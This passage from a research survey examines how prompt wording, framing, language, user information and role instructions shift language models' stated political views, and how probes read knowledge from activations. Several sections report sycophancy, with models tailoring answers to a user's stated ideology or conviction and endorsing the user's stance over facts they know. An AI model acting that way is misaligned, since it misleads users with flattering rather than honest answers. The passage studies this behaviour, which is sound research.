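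The direct answers were sometimes less accurate than the continuations. When the models continued a text in which the die had landed on an even number, they gave odd numbers almost no probability, but they often answered direct questions about the same situation incorrectly.

Mondal and colleagues treat the uneven continuations as errors, but under Wagner and Abend's distinction between completions and events, they could be correct if writers mention some faces more often than others. A fairer test would be to state a distribution and ask the model to draw from it.

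Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. When one prompt described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. The model wasn't simply confused about the prompts, because it correctly named the distribution's type and parameters in at least 90% of cases for five of the six types tested.

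Changing the temperature can't fix the coin example, because "heads" would stay more likely than "tails" at any setting. Across 100 distributions of other types, even the best temperature for each one removed only 19% of the error. Verbalized sampling removed about 12%. The probabilities it produced had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the correct ones, where 1 means no overlap. A model can therefore name a distribution correctly and still give the wrong probabilities for it. Larger models did no better in this test without extra training.

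The diaper experiment gives similar evidence for a much larger model. When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose a brand, it picked Pampers almost every time at prices below 30 cents and less often at higher prices, about half the time at 34 cents. In a second version, they asked it to state the probability that it would buy each brand. The probability it gave for Pampers stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price. Someone relying on the stated probabilities would conclude that price hardly affects GPT-4o's choice.

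Sun and Zhang do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that models may be unable to express their choice probabilities, much as people struggle to say how strong their preferences are. The two prompts may also have led GPT-4o to do different tasks. It may have compared the two products when asked to choose, but estimated how shoppers in general behave when asked for percentages. Either way, a researcher who wants to know how often a model gives an answer should count its replies or read its token probabilities.

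Training can reduce the mismatch. Arabi and colleagues sampled a group of answers to each prompt and gave answer x the reward

A(x) = 2 × [target probability of x − share of the other samples that gave x]

Suppose the target for heads is 0.3 but 60% of the other samples are heads. A sample of heads then gets a reward of −0.6 and a sample of tails gets +0.6, which pushes the model toward the target. Training lowered the probability of heads for the coin from 0.678 to 0.041, which is far closer to the correct value but still eight times as high. The typical error fell by 36% on the 100 distributions of other types, none of which had appeared in training.

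### What makes a list of views a good one

Someone who asks for the main views on a public question needs a list that covers the views people hold and doesn't invent others. If the list is meant to show how opinion is divided, it also needs to show accurately how common each view is. A long list can fail on all three counts if it gives ten wordings of two common positions, adds a position nobody defends, and presents them all as equally popular.

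Researchers who want models to reflect human disagreement distinguish three aims. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

| Aim | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Cover the range of views that people support | Present the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change |
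| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully follow a perspective that the user specifies | Answer with priority for people with limited mobility |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as a chosen population does | Favor the three options in 50%, 30% and 20% of replies |

The first aim is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that the public considers acceptable. A model can meet one aim and fail another. If it gives a single view in each reply and matches the population's proportions over many runs, it achieves distributional pluralism, but each user sees only one view. If it lists all three views every time, it achieves Overton pluralism but doesn't show which view is most common.

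Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured coverage and invention separately. They collected human responses to open-ended tasks and represented them as embeddings. Coverage is the share of human responses close to at least one model response. The in-range rate is the share of model responses close to at least one human response. In their example, people give four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. The model's responses are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model covers three of the four human responses, and two of its three responses are in range.

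They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on finding uses for objects, naming unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. As a baseline, they measured a second, equally large group of human responses in the same way.

| Source of responses | Coverage, object uses | In range, object uses | Coverage, fan fiction | In range, fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 97% | 40% | 97% |
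| Models, temperature 1 | 50% | 92% | 53% | 96% |
| Second human group | 89% | 90% | 89% | 90% |

The higher temperature brought out more of the human range but also more responses outside it. About 10% of the second human group's responses were outside the range too, so being outside it doesn't make a response invalid, though Yang and colleagues suggest that such responses are less useful. Even at a temperature of 1, the models' responses were in range more often than the humans' were. The models' main weakness was that they missed much of what people wrote, especially the more unusual responses. Combining several models' responses helped less with each model added, and the combined responses still covered less than the human group did.

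These tasks are creative, so they don't directly measure how well models cover political or moral views. But they show why a benchmark needs a human baseline. No sample of limited size covers everything, so a coverage of 53% would be hard to interpret without the second human group.

Matching proportions also requires deciding whose views to count. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups. In one group, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Wu and Bodhwani also found that research is uneven across the three aims. The studies that met their criteria included 18 evaluations of distributional pluralism and 16 of steerable pluralism, but only 4 of Overton pluralism.

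Developers can train a model to give answers in the right proportions if they have survey data. Arabi and colleagues applied their method to draws from an urn and to survey answers from different countries. It removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts that stated the target proportions, and 56% to 69% when the prompts gave only the context, such as the respondent's country.

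## How wording and framing change the view a model states

Running one prompt many times shows how often a model gives each answer to that prompt, but the model may answer differently when the question is reworded. Researchers have found many such changes, but discussions of "prompt sensitivity" often group together changes that mean different things.

| Change to the prompt | Example | What a different answer would show |
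|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | "Your view" becomes "your opinion" | The answer depends on details that have no bearing on the question |
| Order or format of the options | "Unknown" moves from last place to first | The model reacts to positions, labels or the form of the question |
| Loaded terms | "The Ukrainian government" becomes "the Kiev regime" | The answer follows the side that uses the term |
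| Built-in premise | The question assumes that immigration lowers wages | The model accepts the assumption or works within it, perhaps with no change in its position on policy |
| Information about the user | "I am conservative" | The model adapts its answer to the person asking |
| Language | Turkish instead of Greek | The answer depends on what the model learned from texts in that language, or on the translation |
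| Instruction to speak as someone | "Pretend that you are a member of Congress" | The model has learned something about how such a person would answer |

A paraphrase gives a model no reason to change its answer, so a reversal suggests that it has no settled answer. Information about the user is sometimes a good reason to change it. The best answer to "which party should I vote for?" depends on what the user wants, but the best answer to "should the United States send military aid to Israel?" does not. Asking a model to speak as someone changes the question from what is right to what that person would say. In every case, researchers also have to compare any change in the answer with the variation between runs of the same prompt.

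### Forced questionnaires and neutral paraphrases

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed the problem with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The test has no neutral option, so respondents have to agree or disagree. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten used forced-choice prompts.

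When the prompt didn't require a choice, the models often didn't pick an option. Three of the four GPT models never did, and even the model that picked one most often, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to do so about a quarter of the time. Of 100 such replies that the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. A forced-choice test can therefore measure an answer that the model would rarely give otherwise.

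Röttger and colleagues then kept the forced choice and changed only the opening question, using ten versions. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B's did so on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but each moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

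The researchers set the temperature to 0, which rules out random sampling as the main cause of the contradictions but can also exaggerate small changes. If the probability of "agree" is 0.52 with one wording and 0.48 with another, greedy decoding reverses the answer because of a difference of four percentage points. The study doesn't show how many of the contradictions were this close.

When the prompt instead asked for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any. If the open format had only brought out more considered opinions, some changes should have gone the other way, so the format itself probably affected how inclined the models were to agree.

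Survey researchers call a similar tendency in people acquiescence bias, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as endorsing assertions in questions regardless of their content. Models don't consistently show this bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study by Braun (2025) of 37,975 question variations, in which models leaned toward "no" in English. In its own tests, some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no". A researcher who only asks "do you agree?" can't tell whether the answer reflects a bias toward one of these words or an opinion.

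The order of the options can also change a model's individual answers, even when the average hardly changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social stereotypes, with "unknown" as one of three options. Rotating the options changed whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8% of the questions. These changes mostly canceled out, so using a single fixed order would have misjudged the overall rate of abstaining by only 0.21 percentage points. Option order therefore matters little when comparing models, but it matters a good deal when making a claim about one question.

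Newer models seem to answer more consistently. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. Shuffling the options made little difference except for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Röttger and colleagues had expected that more training might reduce the instability. Even the models they tested gave the same opinion on some propositions under every wording, so they recommend making claims about a specific question in a specific setting rather than about a model's values in general.

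### Loaded terms and built-in premises

In their POLI-SHIFT study, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues examined politically meaningful changes. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The questions covered ten topics, including abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza. Some topics didn't apply in all three countries studied (the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia), which left 23 combinations of topic and country.

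The models answered on a five-point scale or in up to 50 words of their own. Three of the open-weight models also rated every open answer on the same scale, and the researchers used the median rating. A high score means support for the position the researchers labeled "pro", such as military aid to Ukraine. They wrote "pro" and "anti" versions of the questions, each leaning toward that side, and subtracted the average score under the "anti" version from the average under the "pro" version. A positive difference means the answers moved toward the side the prompt favored, and the largest possible difference is 4 points.

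| Change and answer format | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms, multiple choice | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.16 to 1.01 |
| Loaded terms, open answers | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Premises, multiple choice | 0.37 to 1.26 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| Premises, open answers | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

Across all ten models and both formats, the average difference was 0.74 points for loaded terms and 1.14 points for premises. The effect of loaded terms was largest for Gaza (1.10) and smallest for immigration (0.28), and it varied little between countries.

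Usually the model only became more or less supportive, but sometimes it changed sides. The reversal rates for loaded terms given in the first section, 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones, average the two formats. Open-weight models changed sides in 24.0% of pairs in multiple choice and 9.8% in open answers. Most of the reversals among closed models came from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The difference between open and closed models is therefore less general than the two averages suggest.

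Random variation can't explain most of these reversals. It would move answers away from the side that the terms favor about as often as toward it, but in the open answers, no more than 1.0% of pairs reversed against the expected direction. The exact reversal rate is less certain because it depends on the rater. When a single model rated the open answers, the rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%.

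Loaded terms can also differ in meaning. One pair of statements about aid to Ukraine replaced "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation". The word "unprovoked" implies that Russia is to blame, and someone who accepts that has a better reason to support the aid. A change of answer shows that the model responds to the political content of the words, but it doesn't show whether the model is following the speaker's side or accepting the implied claim.

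The premise results need even more careful interpretation because, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues warn, the opposed premises are independent statements, not minimal rewordings of one question. On immigration, one premise was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and the opposing premise was that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs. A person could accept both without changing which policy they support.

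On average, the open-weight models rated their agreement with "pro" statements at 4.29 and with "anti" statements at 2.47. The researchers reversed the second figure to put it on the same political scale as the first (6 − 2.47 = 3.53). The premise effect is the difference between 4.29 and 3.53, or 0.76. In 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, a model tended to agree with both sets of statements. The scoring counts such a combination as a shift, and these cases produced 38.0% of the total effect.

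In the open format, the prompt put the premise inside the question: "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A cooperative model will explain how, and a rater will probably place that explanation on the anti-immigration side. The largest effects in the table may therefore partly measure how often models answer a question as asked. These effects still matter to users, who may get a one-sided explanation, but they are weak evidence that the model's position on immigration changed.

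### Information about the user

POLI-SHIFT also placed a short biography of the user before unchanged survey questions. The biographies covered 2,700 combinations of political ideology, race, gender, age and education. The researchers left out Falcon 3, which they lacked the computing resources to run on this part, and Gemini, which gave usable ratings for only 59% of these prompts and failed more often when the user was conservative.

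The models adapted their answers much more to users' stated ideology than to demographic stereotypes. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, by 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. After accounting for the other factors, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the remaining variation in each model's answers, while no other characteristic explained more than 2%.

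Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models also adapt when the user gives no information. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most, and varied one introductory sentence. The table shows the share of questions on which a model's answer was closer to those of Democrats. It also shows how often the models said, in a follow-up test on 30 questions, that the person asking wanted the Democratic answer.

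| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats | Models say the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When asked who was behind the plain questionnaire, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Explicitly introducing the questioner as a university researcher changed the answers by at most 5 percentage points. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual test prompt isn't neutral, because the models treat it as coming from someone who expects left-leaning answers. They do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write one.

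The models may have been following an instruction rather than being sycophantic, because the introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right. This would happen if every model simply obeyed and gave typical Republican answers, because the ones that started furthest left would have the furthest to move. Törnberg and Schimmel reject this explanation because they think obedience would produce the opposite pattern. The models' guesses about what the asker wants are better evidence for sycophancy, though Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer.

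The two studies also differ on which users move the answers more. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the shift toward conservatives was about eight times as large as the shift toward progressives. In POLI-SHIFT, a liberal label moved six of the eight models further than a conservative label did. The reason may be that POLI-SHIFT compared both labels with a politically neutral user, while Törnberg and Schimmel compared theirs with prompts that gave no information about the user, which already led to left-leaning answers.

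A more direct test of sycophancy has the user endorse one side and then the other. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed with both sides of certain topics when the prompt was written as a casual chat with a friend. It endorsed the user's stance 93% of the time with that prompt, but only 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment.

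The way users express an opinion also affects a model's answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy rose as users moved from questions to statements to expressions of conviction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarizes a study in which Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a user's opinion can override facts the model knows, and that "I think" has a stronger effect than attributing the same opinion to a third person.

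### How often answers stay the same

A January 2026 study of 24 disputed issues by Alali and colleagues counted how many answers changed with the prompt and how many stayed the same. The researchers asked nine models a direct question about each issue, paraphrased three ways, and took each model's majority answer. They then added a brief argument for the other side or arguments for both, reversed the question (from "justified" to "unjustified", for example), or translated it.

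| Change | Cases in which the majority answer changed | Share of cases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the other side | 45 of 216 | 20.8% |
| Arguments for both sides | 37 of 216 | 17.1% |
| Reversed question | 27 of 216 | 12.5% |
| Translation (seven models, 18 issues) | 30 of 126 | 23.8% |

In 118 of the 216 cases, or 55%, the model's stance stayed the same under every method tested. Grok-3-mini's stance changed on only five issues, while Mistral 7B's changed on 19. No method changed any model's majority answer on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. DeepSeek's answers supported China's policies in Xinjiang with or without a counterargument.

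GPT-5's answer about the Arab Spring was less stable. It first replied that democratic aspirations were the main cause, and after a brief counterargument it replied that they were not. Both replies mentioned much the same factors, including unemployment, corruption and demands for freedom and dignity, but gave them different weight.

Some of these changes may be random, because each paraphrase received only one reply, at a temperature of 0.9. Suppose a model takes one side in 80% of its replies whatever the prompt. The majority of three replies will be on that side 89.6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four further majorities differs from the first is about 42%. A model unaffected by the prompt changes could therefore appear to change its stance on about two issues in five. Most models were probably more consistent than this on many of the issues, but the 118 stable cases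 are still more informative than the 98 unstable ones, because random variation can produce a false change much more easily than agreement across five sets of replies.

### The language of the prompt

Seven of the issues involved countries with different languages, so Alali and colleagues translated the questions on those issues into both languages. The models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini favored Greece when prompted in Greek and Türkiye when prompted in Turkish. The researchers suggest that a Turkish prompt makes the model rely more on Turkish texts, which more often support the Turkish position. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the training data.

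*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the passages for and against, then placed the neutral ones on a scale between them. The result shows how far a model's supposedly neutral text leans toward its own case for or against the position, but not which side the model would choose.

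Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these scores, meaning the variation that depends on language, topic or model. Topic accounted for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and two languages that differed on one topic could agree or swap positions on another.

Only 12% of all the variation in this comparison was systematic. Language accounted for about 7% of the total and the choice of model for between 1% and 2%. The other 88% was variation among the ten neutral passages for the same model, language and topic. This variation was just as large at a temperature of 0, so Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the wording of the prompts. But the prompts were not strict paraphrases. One might ask for a news article about the economic side of climate change and another for a report on technology. The researchers estimate that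 differences between prompts explain at most 45.3% of this variation, so some of the rest may be measurement noise.

Translation is the other main uncertainty. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a shared pattern could come from the languages or from the translator's choices. As a rough check, the researchers compared synonyms within one language, such as "about" and "regarding". Switching synonyms moved the score by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for switching languages and 0.085 for switching models. Language probably has an effect of its own, but word choice could account for much of the difference between languages.

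### Instructions to speak as someone

Explicitly assigning a model a role usually moves its answers in the expected direction. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes an experiment by Batzner and colleagues in which six commercial models played the leaders of German parliamentary groups and responded to 418 political statements. The models moved toward each party's positions. Batzner and colleagues called this steerability, the ability to follow a requested perspective, rather than sycophancy, because the models were following the prompt's instructions.

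A model can still portray a group poorly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey-based studies often assume, without checking, that a model can be reliably steered toward a culture's perspective. In their own tests, they found significant limitations. A role-played answer is therefore uncertain evidence even about the group the model is imitating.

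Aldahoul and colleagues gave their models the roles of voters, judges and members of Congress. They argue that a model has a family of answer distributions, one for each combination of role, instructions and settings, rather than a single ideology that researchers can estimate. The speaker mixture described earlier would produce such a family, because each prompt changes the weights of the speakers the model has learned. However, the researchers' main conclusions held when they removed the roles, so the distributions can have a lot in common.

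### From "it can say it" to "it holds it"

When a new prompt brings out an unexpected opinion, people may conclude that it has uncovered something the model really believes. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A prompt led the model to state view V.
2. The model could state V only if it had learned V in training.
3. So V is among the model's views.

The second step fails when the prompt supplies the view. Suppose a user proposes that towns choose their mayors by lottery from local beekeepers, gives two reasons, and asks whether the model agrees. If the model says yes and repeats the reasons, it has stated a view that probably appears nowhere in its training text. The model must still have learned whatever its reply adds to the prompt, which is a weaker version of the step. A bare "yes" adds almost nothing, unlike the coherent case for abolishing inheritance in the earlier example.

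Role-play is a reason to doubt that a model holds every view it has learned. A model that can argue either side of a dispute on request has learned both views, so if learning a view meant holding it, GPT-4o-mini would believe both that Greece is in the right and that Türkiye is. If a model did hold many conflicting views, "the model's view" would mean only an answer that it gives under some prompt, and knowing that answer would not help a user predict its answer to a different prompt.

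Deference to the user weakens the argument even when the model has learned V and nobody has assigned it a role. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model would defend V under neutral wording. In a friendly chat with a user who supports V, the model would agree with the user 97% of the time if it would defend V under neutral wording, and 93% of the time if it wouldn't. Agreement would then raise the researcher's estimate to only 51%. Disagreement would lower it to 30%, because deference can't explain why a model would disagree with the user.

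Two prompts that lean in opposite directions are more informative than a single leading prompt. If the model supports a view whether the prompt leans toward it or against it, the prompts are unlikely to be the cause. If its answer follows the prompt each time, the result shows how easily prompts change its answer. The same caution applies to the model's default answer, because it also comes from a prompt and, if Törnberg and Schimmel are right, partly from a guess about who is asking.

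A reframed prompt can show that a default answer is fragile, and it can bring out arguments and facts that the model has learned but doesn't usually mention. It can also make a minority answer easier to find. To check whether a view V was already a minority answer, a researcher can run the original neutral prompt several hundred times. If V appears in 5% of those runs, the new wording has made an existing answer more common. If V never appears in 300 runs, its probability under the original prompt is almost certainly below 1%. The model may still have learned the case for V, but its endorsement of V then comes largely from the new prompt.

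## Knowledge and positions a model computes but does not state

Rerunning or rewording a prompt only shows what a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to the next-token probabilities. The model computes these in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces a new list for every token, often thousands of numbers long. The activations may contain evidence of a better answer than the one the model gives, or of a position it never states. If so, even a very large sample of the model's answers would give an incomplete picture of what it has learned.

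### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, they might give the model thousands of statements labeled true or false, record the activations of one layer at the end of each statement, and fit the formula

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the model. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth, or about something that goes with it, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

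The standing objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they can read. For example, activations might reveal whether a question uses British spelling even if the spelling has no effect on the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, notes that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing. The problem is worse with more complex probes because they may infer features that the model never uses, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains.

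*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's failure to find information is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might find it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which three decoding methods failed to read the answer in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, yet researchers could still steer the model's output with activation patterns.

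Probes for truth also tend to do worse on realistic material. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with statements built from templates, and their best probe for Llama 2 reached an average accuracy of 83%. When they trained and tested probes on answers that two models wrote to trivia questions, average accuracy was 55% to 59%, depending on the model and layer. These were difficult cases, because they kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time.

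An accurate probe may only be detecting that a question is hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. The two worked about equally well. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but there was no such advantage in mathematics. Most of the information these probes used was therefore also present in the other model's activations.

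### Better knowledge or better calibration

Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers have concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of factual questions. GPT-J's accuracy on the three sets was 61.8%, 84.1% and 50.4%, while the probe's was 62.5%, 88.6% and 71.0%.

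Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. In many disagreements, the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe was close to undecided, so the probe estimated the uncertainty better but did not firmly identify the right answer. In other cases, the model and the probe were each better on different questions, and combining them improved on the probe alone in four of six tests. Disagreements in which both were confident and the probe was right were common only on the third set, where the probe also made many errors.

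The comparison also favors the probe because the probe is trained on many labeled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on the labeled questions, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a stricter test that looks at all plausible answers to a question. Let S(q, a) be any score for answer a to question q that researchers can compute from the model. The model's knowledge of the answer is then

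K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

A K of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The knowledge is external if the score S uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if S can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

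The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each produced one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. If the dataset's correct answer was not among them, the researchers added it. They compared a linear probe with three external scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it.

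One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with the same number as a BMW engine. The table shows some of Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of confirming it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
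| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The most common answer was "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the 1,000 samples. The probe ranked all the pairs correctly but gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so a perfect K doesn't imply confidence.

The probe had a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of confirming the answer, so models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

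For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it first. This fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain this when there are many candidates, since a random ranking of 200 wrong answers and one right one would put the right one first 0.5% of the time.

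In these cases, however, the researchers had supplied the answer. The probe shows that the model's activations distinguish the right name once it is in the input, which is closer to recognizing a name than to recalling it. The practical gain was also modest: choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that.

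*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for economic statistics in models with up to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often gave more accurate estimates than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. As in the 2023 experiments, the linear model was given known values that the language model was not.

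### A verdict lost at the threshold

A model can also give a wrong answer even though its output probabilities contain the information needed for the right one. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, which usually reversed its meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

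A probe on the same model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96. AUC is the probability that a random valid conclusion gets a higher score than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,200 problems used 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data.

They then looked at the model's own scores for the two answers. The margin m is the score for YES minus the score for NO. If these are the only two answers allowed,

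P(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

and greedy decoding picks YES whenever m is above 0. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe or training. But it was above 0 for every item, so the model's answer was always the same.

Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At the new threshold, an answer counts as YES only if the model gives YES a probability of at least 0.95. Suppose two conclusions have margins of 3.5 and 2.5, which correspond to YES probabilities of 0.97 and 0.92. Greedy decoding outputs YES for both, but only the first meets the new threshold. Because the most likely answer is the same in both cases, someone without access to the probabilities would need hundreds of runs per item to see the difference.

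The repair requires little information. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which assumes that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 82%. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly the threshold, but changed the order of the items much less.

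Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates right from wrong | Access to the activations |
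| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these, because there is no verdict to recover |

The logic problems were mainly a case of miscalibration. The margin's AUC was 0.89 and the probe's was 0.96, where chance is 0.5, so the output scores alone provided more than four-fifths of the probe's gain over chance. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the two AUCs were almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.99.

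In a second task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and had to say whether a stated end position was right. With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance (0.5), so there was almost no verdict to find. With two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe. The margin, which comes from the output scores, was less than half as far above chance as the probe, so the result for the logic problems doesn't hold for every task.

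The experiment may also help explain why rewording a question changes the answer. Across 90 versions of the logic prompt and five models, accuracy fell as the margins moved further from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC varied much less. Some of the reversals on contested questions might likewise occur because a new wording shifts a model toward yes or no without changing how it ranks the positions. The experiment did not test this, because it used questions with correct answers.

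The all-YES result is extreme because the model was so small. The 4-billion-parameter version got 93% right without any correction. Some of the probe's success also came from invalid conclusions sounding odd, since a probe reached an AUC of 0.82 even without the premises. When an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them. This contrast is better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with its premises.

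### Why the two studies disagree

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their explanation doesn't fit *Inside-Out* very well. K depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change that order, so a misplaced threshold can't produce the 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with three scores based on the output probabilities.

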